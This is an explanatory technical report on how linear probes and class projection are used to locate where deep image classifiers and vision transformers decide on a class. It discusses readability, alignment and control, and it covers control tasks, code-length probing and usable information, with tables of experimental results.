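# Linear probes and projection onto output classes as ways to locate classification decisions in deep networks

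## What it means to ask where a network decides on a class

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "ping-pong ball". Modern classifiers are mostly deep neural networks, which are long chains of numerical steps, called layers, whose settings come from training on labelled pictures. The label appears only at the end of the chain, so researchers who want to know how a network arrives at it have to inspect the numbers in between. Two common tools for this are the linear probe and class projection. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers from one layer to see whether it can recover the class from them. Class projection applies the network's own last step to the numbers from an earlier layer, which gives a score for every class without any new training.

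People use linear probes and class projection to say where in a network a classification happens. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), a paper on language models, uses a method related to class projection to look for "key decision points" between the first layer and the last. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a network that sorts the debris of particle collisions, and they title one section "When Does the Model Commit to Its Prediction?" This question has at least four answers, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of the parts of a classifier.

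### From pixels to probabilities

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a grid of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer computes new numbers from these, and each later layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it. A *hidden state* is the vector of numbers that the network holds for an input, or for one part of it, after a given layer. It is called hidden because it lies between input and output, but anyone with a copy of the network can print it out.

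In the last step, the network multiplies its final hidden state by the *output matrix*, a table of learned weights with one row for each class. Multiplying a row by the hidden state entry by entry and adding up the products gives that class's raw score, or *logit*. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If zebra, horse and impala were the only classes and had logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Softmax never changes the order, so the class with the highest logit is the network's answer.

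Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this directly pushes only the last layer to produce hidden states that suit a linear classifier. If a linear classifier can also separate the classes well in earlier layers, that is a by-product of training.

When Alain and Bengio wrote, the standard image classifier was the convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each filter matches at each location, so the hidden state is a stack of maps. The maps get smaller and more numerous with depth. In ResNet-50, which they examined, a layer partway through has 28 by 28 locations with 512 numbers at each, and the last layers have 7 by 7 locations with 2,048 numbers at each. The network averages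 over the locations and multiplies the result by the output matrix. That matrix has 2,048 columns, so it does not fit the 512-number states of earlier layers, but a probe can be sized to fit any layer.

### Inside a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to pictures with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 × 224-pixel picture yields 14 × 14 = 196 of them. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The sum is the starting value of an *image token*, the hidden state that the network keeps for that patch. Alongside the 196 image tokens, the network keeps a *[CLS] token* (short for "class"), which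 starts out identical for every picture.

The 197 vectors then pass through a series of blocks. The "Base" size of the model has 12 blocks, and every vector has 768 numbers throughout. Each block contains an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). For each token, the attention layer computes weights over all the tokens and uses them to mix in information from elsewhere in the picture. The MLP transforms each token separately, so information moves between tokens only in the attention layers.

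Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, write the work of block *b* on the hidden state *x* of a token in two steps, which in slightly simplified notation are:

x′ = x(b−1) + attention(x(b−1))

x(b) = x′ + MLP(x′)

(The attention term also depends on the other tokens, and the equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling before each layer.) The running sum is called the *residual stream*, a term that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also says of transformers in general.

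At the end, the network takes the final state of the [CLS] token alone and multiplies it by the output matrix, which Vilas and colleagues call E:

p = softmax(E · x_cls)

For a Base model with 1,000 classes, E has 1,000 rows of 768 numbers. Vilas and colleagues treat each row as a *class prototype*, because it encodes the pattern that raises the score of its class when the [CLS] token contains it. The name can mislead. The zebra row is a list of learned weights, and nobody made it by averaging pictures of zebras. (Readers who go to the original papers should also know that Dosovitskiy and colleagues use the letter E for the matrix that turns patches into vectors. Their classifier ends in a single output matrix only after its final round of training, called fine-tuning; before that, the last step has an extra layer. Some later variants average the image tokens and do without [CLS].)

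Ignoring the final normalisation, the zebra logit is a sum of 25 contributions. The final [CLS] state of a Base model is a starting vector plus 24 layer outputs, and multiplying each of these by the zebra row gives its contribution to the logit. Some contributions may be negative, so a late layer can cancel what an early one contributed. The arithmetic gives no reason to call any one of the 25 the decision.

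Every hidden state has 768 numbers, so a researcher can multiply any hidden state by E to get 1,000 class scores. But training applies E only to the last state of [CLS], so it takes experiments to find out whether the scores mean anything for an image token or for [CLS] six blocks earlier.

### Four questions about one zebra

Suppose a Base vision transformer classifies a photograph of a zebra in dry grass as "zebra". At which of its 12 blocks did it decide on that class? The block numbers given for this example are invented for illustration, but the experiments cited alongside them are real.

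"Where" can mean *presence*: at which layer do the hidden states hold information about the class in any form at all? For the network as a whole the answer is the input, before block 1. Alain and Bengio derive this from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Since each layer computes its states from the previous layer's and from nothing else,

I(class; later layer) ≤ I(class; earlier layer)

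where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No layer can add information about zebras that the pixels lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion, printed once as a picture and once as the raw hexadecimal code of the file. The code contains at least as much information, but nobody could read it in time to run. Presence in a whole layer is thus no help in locating a decision. It becomes informative for a single token. The [CLS] token is the same vector for every picture at the start, so it holds nothing about the zebra until the first attention layer brings something in.

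*Linear readability* is more demanding. It requires a layer at which a linear classifier can tell the zebra from the other 999 classes. Such a classifier only computes a weighted sum for each class and picks the largest. It is unlikely to succeed on raw pixels, because zebras appear in many sizes, poses and positions, but deeper layers make the classes much easier to separate. Suppose a classifier trained on the [CLS] states after block 6 gets the zebra right. Choosing a layer this way still requires deciding how much accuracy is enough, since accuracy tends to rise gradually with depth.

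The third meaning is *alignment*, the layer at which the hidden state points towards the zebra prototype more than towards any other, so that multiplying it by E ranks zebra first. A newly trained classifier can use any direction in the 768-dimensional space, whereas E is limited to its existing rows. If zebras differ from horses along a direction at right angles to the zebra row, the new classifier can use that difference even though it doesn't change the zebra logit. So alignment can come later than readability, at block 9 for our zebra.

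Rai and Ganguly found an extreme case in their particle classifier, a small transformer that separates sprays of particles produced by top quarks from other sprays. After the fourth layer, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states scored 0.977, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The network's own output step, applied to the same states, scored 0.111, so it ranked most pairs backwards. One block later, both scored above 0.97. The size of the gap calls for some caution because Rai and Ganguly averaged the hidden states over all the particles in a spray, and the output step never receives such an average in normal use. Still, a linear classifier could recover the class at a depth where the output step got it wrong.

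Alignment is also easy to over-interpret. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied the output step to the [CLS] token at each layer of a Base model and recorded the first layer at which the correct class ranked first. Further training on blurred pictures moved that layer earlier for blurred test pictures, and Gao and colleagues take this to suggest that the retrained networks can tell the right class sooner. They may be right, but the measurement shows only earlier alignment, and a linear classifier might have read the class just as early in the original network. A class that ranks first at one layer also may not stay first. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that in language models, later layers may overwrite an answer that ranks first at layer 10.

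That leaves *control*, which concerns the layer at which changing the hidden state changes the answer. The usual experiment, activation patching, replaces a hidden state with one from another picture and runs the remaining layers. The result depends on how much is replaced. Replacing all 197 vectors with those of a horse picture, after any block, produces the horse picture's output, since the later layers receive nothing else. This is as uninformative as presence in a whole layer. If only the [CLS] token is replaced after block 6, the answer may well remain "zebra", because six more attention layers can refill [CLS] with information from image tokens that still come from the zebra picture. Suppose that replacing [CLS] starts to change the answer at block 11.

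For this photograph, then, the decision forms at the input, at block 6, at block 9 or at block 11.

Information about the answer does not always become readable before it starts to affect the output. For *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, then tested how well linear classifiers could read the count from each token and whether swapping that token changed the answer. The [CLS] token followed the order described above. Linear classifiers read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the final ones. For the image tokens that covered the shapes, swapping one in the middle layers could change the answer, although linear classifiers read the count from these tokens poorly. In the final layers, the classifiers passed 90% accuracy, but swapping the tokens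 had no effect. The experiment used one network and artificial pictures, so the exact depths may not carry over. However, the lack of effect after the last attention layer must hold for any transformer that classifies from [CLS] alone, because image tokens can no longer influence [CLS] at that point, even if a linear classifier can read the class from them.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured control on more natural pictures, with a ResNet-50 and a Base vision transformer. They took a visual cue, such as the land or water behind a bird, and made a matching picture without it. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the hidden states at the cue's location with those from the matching picture. In early layers this undid most of the cue's effect on the predicted class, but past a certain depth it no longer did. The median depth ranged from 57% to 66% of the way through the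 network, depending on the network and the dataset, and individual pictures varied widely. Wang and Lu conclude only that, past this depth, replacing the hidden states at the original location is no longer enough to remove the cue's influence, which may by then be elsewhere.

Of the four meanings, a linear probe addresses linear readability, which is whether a classifier trained on one layer's hidden states can recover the class from them. Class projection addresses alignment, which is how far a hidden state already points towards the prototype of each class. It is the image counterpart of the *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. Neither tool changes anything inside the network, so neither can establish control.

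From here on, "projection" always means multiplying a hidden state by the output matrix. The literature also uses the word for deleting a direction from a hidden state, which this report calls "removal". To remove a direction u of length 1 from a hidden state h, one computes h − (h · u)u, which has no component along u. This second use is closer to the meaning in linear algebra, where applying a projection again has no further effect. Ravfogel and colleagues called their removal method "iterative nullspace projection" in 2020, and Wang and Lu cite it under that name.

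## How a linear probe works and what it reveals

Alain and Bengio compare linear probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places in a network at once. A thermometer should not warm the thing it measures, and the procedure they set out in 2016 includes a safeguard for that. For a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, it goes as follows:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights can no longer change.
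2. Run a set of labelled pictures through it and save each picture's hidden state at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the saved hidden states.
4. Measure the classifier's error on pictures left out of its training.
5. Do the same for every other layer, with a new classifier each time.

The classifier in step 3 computes

p = softmax(W h + b)

where h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one number per class that shifts that class's score equally for all pictures. This is nearly the network's own last step, with W in place of the output matrix E. But E comes with the network, whereas the researcher fits a new W for each layer.

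Fitting the probe means lowering the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p(correct class) over the training pictures. With natural logarithms, a picture's loss is 0.17 if the probe gives its correct class a probability of 0.84, and 3.2 if the probability is 0.04. Saving the hidden states first makes fitting much faster. On ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 pictures per second through the network but read 6,000 saved hidden states per second from disk.

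### Why the fit is convex and the network stays frozen

For one picture with correct class y, the cross-entropy can be rewritten as

loss = log(Σ exp(z_c)) − z_y, where z = W h + b

and the sum runs over all classes c. Since h is fixed, every score z_c is a linear function of the probe's weights. The log-sum term is convex, meaning that its graph is shaped like a bowl with no separate dips, and neither subtracting a linear term nor averaging over pictures changes that. Training therefore cannot get stuck in a dip that is worse than the best solution. If a probe does badly at some layer, and its training ran long enough, the reason lies in the hidden states or in the limits of linear classifiers. A probe with extra layers of its own would lose this guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use one.

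The network has to stay frozen because its hidden states would otherwise shift to suit the probe, and the researcher would be measuring an effect of the probe itself. Training uses gradients, which give the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss. A probe's loss has gradients for the probe's own weights and, through h, for all the network's weights in the layers below. With a finished network, it is enough to leave the weights unchanged, but anyone who runs probes while the network is still training has to keep the probe's gradients from reaching the network, for example with TensorFlow's stop_gradient command. Inception v3, another image classifier that Alain and Bengio examined, has a built-in classifier partway through that looks like a probe, but its gradients help train the layers below.

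### Cutting large layers down to size

The early layers of Inception v3 hold a few million numbers each. A probe from one million numbers to 1,000 classes needs a billion weights, or about 4 gigabytes, far more than the network itself. With that many weights, the probe might also memorise its training pictures, which would make the measurement worthless.

For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio pooled each map in the hidden state into a single number, so a layer with 512 maps yields 512 numbers. For Inception v3, they picked 1,000 numbers at random from each layer and used the same ones for every picture. This favours small layers, because 1,000 numbers are a quarter of a layer with 4,000 but only 0.2% of one with 426,320. They concede that they found no fair solution, though 13 of their 17 probes were on layers with more than 100,000 numbers.

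### Probe error layer by layer

The ResNet-50 results come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The "add" layers add each block's output to the network's running sum, much as a transformer does.

| Layer | Numbers per picture after pooling | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| input | 3 | 0.99 |
| add_1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| add_3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| add_4 | 512 | 0.87 |
| add_7 | 512 | 0.76 |
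| add_8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| add_13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| add_14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| add_16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

Random guessing would give an error of 0.999, so the probe at the input performs close to chance. This is partly because pooling leaves only one number for each colour and no information about shape. The hidden states also get wider with depth, but this doesn't explain the whole fall in error. From add_8 to add_13, the error falls from 0.77 to 0.51 while the width stays at 1,024. Between add_7 and add_8, the width doubles but the error rises slightly.

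The class becomes readable gradually across the layers. The largest fall in the probe's error from one "add" layer to the next is 0.10, between add_13 and add_14. The class first counts as readable at add_14 if the probe must get half the pictures right, and at add_16 if it must get two thirds right. Probes on Inception v3 also improved gradually.

### Less information in a more convenient form

The probes become more accurate from layer to layer. This seems odd given the data processing inequality, which implies that information about the class can only stay the same or shrink from one layer to the next.

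A layer can discard information and still make classes easier for a linear probe to separate. For example, no straight line separates points inside a circle centred on the origin from points outside it, so a linear probe on the coordinates (x, y) does poorly. If a layer replaces the coordinates with the single number x² + y², each point's direction from the centre is lost, but a probe can now classify every point correctly by comparing that number with a threshold.

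Probe scores do set a lower limit on information. If H(class) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the hidden state, then

I(class; h) ≥ H(class) − cross-entropy of the probe

where the cross-entropy is the average over new pictures. With 1,000 equally common classes, H(class) is about 10 bits. If a probe near the end of the network has a cross-entropy of 2 bits, the layer holds at least 8 bits about the class. By the data processing inequality, every earlier layer then holds at least 8 bits as well, including layers where the probe was barely better than guessing. A low probe error thus proves that the information is there, while a high one shows only that a linear classifier could not get at it.

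Hidden states can become easier for a linear probe to classify even without training. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while its weights were still random. The probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, and most of the gain came at the first ReLU, a step that sets negative numbers to zero. A good score at some layer is therefore weak evidence that training put information about the class there. Later researchers introduced control tasks, in which the same probe has to learn arbitrary labels, to see how much a probe can achieve by itself.

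### What probes are good for

Probes can reveal faults that don't show up in a network's final accuracy. Alain and Bengio built an MNIST classifier with 128 layers, which is normally too deep to train, and added a shortcut that carried the input past the first half. The network then trained successfully, but probes found no useful signal in the first half, even though the weights there were not zero. The network had learned to classify digits with the second half alone, which was not apparent from its training loss.

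A probe can be trained on any layer of any architecture and for any label, including labels that were never among the network's outputs. In the University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, two separate probes recover the object in a picture and its artistic style from the same [CLS] token of a frozen vision transformer. In late layers, the pictures whose [CLS] tokens are most similar to a given picture's rarely share its style, presumably because other differences between the pictures dominate the comparison. A probe can give those differences little weight and rely on the few directions that carry style.

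Alain and Bengio describe probing as a way to test whether part of a model contains any information about a chosen factor. By their own argument about information and form, however, a linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because it may be in a form the probe can't read. Even if the probe succeeds, the network may not use that information.

### Does readability always improve with depth?

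In 2016, Alain and Bengio probed networks for the classes they were trained to predict and found that probe accuracy improved almost perfectly steadily from layer to layer. Later studies found that the improvement can stop early, and that accuracy for other labels can fall in deeper layers.

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, probes reached 95% of the final accuracy by layer 7. Masarczyk and colleagues call the remaining layers the "tunnel". Probe accuracy hardly changes there, but the hidden states vary in fewer and fewer independent directions, until there are only about as many directions as classes. The tunnel's starting layer depends on the network and the task. Probes on ResNet-34 reached the 95% mark at layer 20 of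 34 on CIFAR-10, and at layer 29 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

A network can need layers even where its probe curve is flat. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's layers to their weights from before training, the network's accuracy dropped sharply.

They then fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun (2024) identifies the likely cause as neural collapse, in which the hidden states of each class bunch together. This doesn't make the training classes harder to tell apart, but it can erase differences needed to separate new classes.

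In 2025 Skean and colleagues reported that probes often work best on the middle layers of language models, but on the final layer of most vision transformers. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) objected in *Layer by layer, module by module* that the vision tests had used only ImageNet, which was part of the networks' training data. Their paper, presented at the *Catch, Adapt, and Operate* workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, examined how the results change with less familiar pictures.

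They fitted probes to the [CLS] token of a Base vision transformer, using 11 datasets that ranged from flowers to sketches and photographs with artificial noise added. On flowers, accuracy did not drop in the later layers. On noisy pictures, it peaked in the middle layers and then declined. After they trained the whole network further on each dataset, accuracy rose towards the last layer, as it had in the 2016 experiments.

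Odonnat and colleagues blame *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the pictures a network trained on and the ones it receives later. But they measure shift indirectly, ranking the datasets by how accurate the network becomes after further training, and heavy noise lowers that accuracy simply because it destroys detail.

### Probing inside the block

The same study also probed at eight points within each block. The MLP in a Base model first expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, then applies an activation function that suppresses most negative values, and finally compresses the result back to 768. The block adds this last result to the residual stream. Probing studies normally use the residual stream after that addition, which is the "hidden state after a layer" in this report. For four of the eight points, these are the accuracies in per cent at whichever block did best:

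| Dataset | Input to the MLP | After the activation function | MLP output | Residual stream after the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 85.3 | 90.0 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 79.1 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.8 | 71.2 | 60.9 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 60.0 | 63.4 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| Sketches | 33.1 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 33.0 |

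The point after the activation function came first on 7 of the 11 datasets, mostly those with corrupted or drawn images, and last on three easy ones. The MLP output came last on the other eight. The paper's text puts that last count at 10 of 12, but its table lists 11 datasets and shows eight. Most of the winning margins are only a few percentage points, and all the results come from a single network.

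Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, extended the test to 15 vision transformers, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and 18 datasets. Probes did best on the activation function's output in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, and on the residual stream after the block in 5.9%. The activation function's output usually has four times as many numbers as the residual stream. Size alone doesn't explain the better results, because the activation function's input has just as many numbers as its output, and on average probes did worse on that input than on the final residual stream.

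The larger study also weakens the claim about depth. Probes most often worked best in the final block, although for some datasets, such as quick drawings, they worked best well before the end. The Base model from the workshop paper was unusual. Its probes averaged 55.2% accuracy after the activation function in the last block, compared with 61.8% on the residual stream. In the next larger model of the same family, probes did better after the activation function, with 68.2% compared with 66.0%.

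In a more controlled test, the researchers trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted copies. The stronger the corruption was, the earlier the best layer came. Because the classes and original images stayed the same, this is better evidence about shift than the ranking of datasets. However, the test measures how well a probe fitted to clean images works on corrupted ones, and a new probe fitted to the corrupted images might do better in late layers. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis, 2025) similarly reports that classifiers on earlier layers often perform better on shifted data than those on the last layer, even when they train only on the original data.

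The possible gain from choosing a better place to probe was smaller in networks with more training. In the original vision transformers, probes at the best place made 15.7% fewer errors than probes at the end of the residual stream. The reduction was 7.6% in DINOv3, a 2025 family trained on far more images. These figures are upper limits because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of 96 to 320 places in each network. They also caution that the model families differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that more training caused the smaller gain.

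These results are limited evidence of where a network makes its own decisions. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet has no output for types of satellite image, so the layer where a probe reads them best is not where the network decides on them. The larger study averaged the image tokens and left out [CLS], the token most of these networks would use to classify. The values after the activation function reach later layers only through the MLP's final compression, where probe accuracy was often lowest, so a class may be easier to read inside a block than in what the block adds to the residual stream.

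## How much of a probe's score comes from the probe

A probe has to be trained, which Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers leaves out. Its accuracy depends both on the information in the hidden states and on what the probe learns from labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggest comparing probes to craftspeople instead, whose results depend on their abilities as well as their materials.

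### Fitting labels that mean nothing

A linear classifier with enough dimensions can fit random labels. In two dimensions, three points that aren't all on one line can be coloured red or blue in 2³ = 8 ways, and a straight line can separate the red points from the blue ones in every case. The four corners of a square have 16 colourings, and a line works for all but the two in which opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ.

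Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. Take n points in d dimensions, in general position (without special alignments such as three points on a line). A flat boundary can then produce

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

of the 2ⁿ possible two-class labellings, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n − 1. For four points on paper this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If n is no larger than d + 1, the boundary can produce every labelling. At n = 2(d + 1) it can produce exactly half of them.

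The [CLS] token of a Base vision transformer is a vector of 768 numbers. A two-class linear probe can therefore fit every possible labelling of 769 pictures and half of the possible labellings of 1,538. At 1,700 pictures, it can fit fewer than one in 20,000. A perfect score on a small training set is thus no evidence that the hidden states hold anything about the class.

Testing on new pictures, as Alain and Bengio did, detects a probe that has memorised random labels, because its accuracy on those pictures is no better than chance, but it doesn't detect a probe that has learned a shortcut that also works on new examples. In language, the obvious shortcut is the identity of the word. "The" is nearly always an article, so a probe that matches each word to its usual label can score well on a layer that holds no information about grammar.

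### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed a test for this shortcut. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 labels such as "plural noun". They then trained the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with meaningless labels, which they made as follows:

1. For each word type, meaning each distinct word however often it occurs, draw one of the 45 labels at random, with common labels coming up more often.
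2. Give that label to every occurrence of the word, in the training and the test sentences alike.

"Run" might become an adverb and stay one whether it serves as a noun or a verb. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task*, and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

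These are their results, in per cent, for probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real labels, but it is also far better at memorising random labels. Shrinking it to ten hidden units barely reduces its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout randomly switches off some of a classifier's inputs during training. It was then the most popular way to limit probe complexity, but it did not reliably make the MLPs more selective.

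But low selectivity does not prove that a probe's extra accuracy is spurious. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. An MLP scored 92.3% and the simplest probe 89.0%, but the MLP scored higher still on the control version, at 93.0%. When they restricted the probes to make them more selective, an MLP with two hidden layers still scored 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the simplest probe. They conclude that the representations contain some information about sentence structure that the simplest probe cannot extract.

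### What a control score depends on

A probe's control accuracy depends both on how well the probe memorises and on how easily it can tell from the hidden states which word they belong to. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave each word a random part of speech and trained three kinds of probe on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. The linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% on the trained model to 35.8% on the random one, and an MLP's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. Their own method, which trains a short prefix for the model's input and takes the answer from the model's output, fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

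So a low control score need not mean a better probe. On the trained model, the prefix method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But it was also the only one that got almost nothing out of the random model on the real labels. It scored 13.1% there, when always guessing the commonest label gives 12.6%, while the MLP scored 47.9%. By one check the prefix method is the worst probe and by the other it is the best. (The comparison between the linear probe and the MLP is less clean, since the MLP received a mixture of all layers and the linear probe only the last.)

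Control labels are most informative when they imitate a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from language models that were solving problems step by step, and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained linear probes to predict from each state whether copying it would produce the right answer. States from early in the solution led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only a state's position.

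Two controls tested how much of the probes' scores came from position. The first gave all states at the same position one shared random label, to test how well a probe can recover the position. The second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes all other information in the labels. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.615 for shared random labels and 0.552 for shuffled labels. The shuffled-label result shows that position alone raises the score only about 0.05 above chance on this task.

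The shuffled version would suit image classifiers better than the original control task, because photographs have no counterpart to word types. A researcher who suspects that a probe recognises zebras by the dry grass could shuffle the class labels among pictures with the same background. The remaining score would show how well the probe can predict the labels from the background.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

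Another check is to keep the real labels but train new probes on an untrained copy of the network. Their accuracy shows how much the architecture and the input provide before the network has learned anything. This can be substantial, as it was in Alain and Bengio's random digit classifier.

Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Linear probes for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo and 96.3% on the untrained network, and MLPs did slightly better on the untrained one. The linear probe's selectivity differed much more, at 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising words, so the similar accuracies had different sources. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. They also report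 that Zhang and Bowman, who found similarly close scores in 2018, could distinguish trained from untrained networks by giving the probes fewer training sentences, since memorising words takes more examples than learning a general rule.

The result also depends on which parts are random. The untrained network in the ELMo comparison still took trained word vectors as input, which helps to explain its high score. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, and their MLP probe's score dropped from 94.0% to 47.9%. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, randomised one layer at a time in nine convolutional networks for ImageNet and left the layers below it trained, which isolates the effect of training on that layer. Their probes reconstructed the layer's input rather than predicting classes, but the same design would work for class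 probes. It would show whether a single step of the probe curve appears without training, while a fully random network would show how much of the whole curve does.

### Charging for the effort

Accuracy on test examples ignores how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort by treating probing as a problem of sending messages. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives probabilities p, the labels cost

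−Σ log₂ p(correct label)

bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy added up over all examples. But Bob has no trained probe at the start, so the total has to include the cost of getting one to him.

In the *online code*, Alice starts by sending the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. She and Bob both train a probe on these labels, so she never has to send the probe itself. She then uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this with growing batches until Bob has all the labels. A layer gets a short code if a probe can learn the labels from few examples. In the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision, so a layer gets a short code if a simple probe is enough.

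Voita and Titov applied both codes to the ELMo task, with an MLP probe that had two hidden layers. The two codes gave similar results. The table shows accuracies in per cent and online code lengths in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, control labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
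| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels take almost twice as many bits to encode. Code length therefore separates the two tasks at a layer where accuracy ranks them in the wrong order.

However, the best layer depends on the measure. Layer 1 has the highest accuracy and the shortest code for the real labels, while layer 2 has the highest selectivity, at 7.9 points compared with 5.6 for layer 1. Making words harder to recognise raises a layer's selectivity, and word identity becomes harder to read with depth whether or not grammar becomes easier. The code length of the real labels is therefore a more direct measure than selectivity of where a label is easiest to read.

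### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the probe into the definition of information. They first fix a set V of classifiers that an observer may use, such as all linear probes. (The set must also let the observer ignore the hidden state and predict from class frequencies alone.) The usable information in a hidden state h is then

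I_V(h → class) = H_V(class) − H_V(class | h)

where H_V(class | h) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier in V can reach from h, and H_V(class) is the lowest it can reach without h. If V contains every possible classifier, this is ordinary mutual information. With linear probes, it is the amount by which the best linear probe improves on class frequencies. If H_V(class) is 10 bits and the best linear probe has a cross-entropy of 4 bits after block 6 and 2 bits after block 9, usable information rises from 6 to 8 bits.

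Usable information can rise from one layer to the next, but mutual information in a whole layer cannot, so Xu and colleagues describe usable information as violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. This wording is better because the inequality applies only to mutual information.

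Usable information is defined by the best classifier in V, but a researcher has to estimate it from a finite number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of that estimate. The limit has two parts, and both typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving the limit takes about four times as many examples. One part also grows with how easily the classifiers in V can fit random noise, which is the same problem as with Cover's count, so a more flexible family of probes needs more examples to reach the same limit.

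### The case for the strongest probe

Some researchers favour complex probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between hidden states and labels. As Spiridonov and colleagues summarise this side of the debate, researchers should use the most expressive probe available, since a weak one underestimates the information. A probe's cross-entropy sets a lower limit on the mutual information. A better probe raises that limit towards the true value without exceeding it, as long as the cross-entropy is the true average over new examples.

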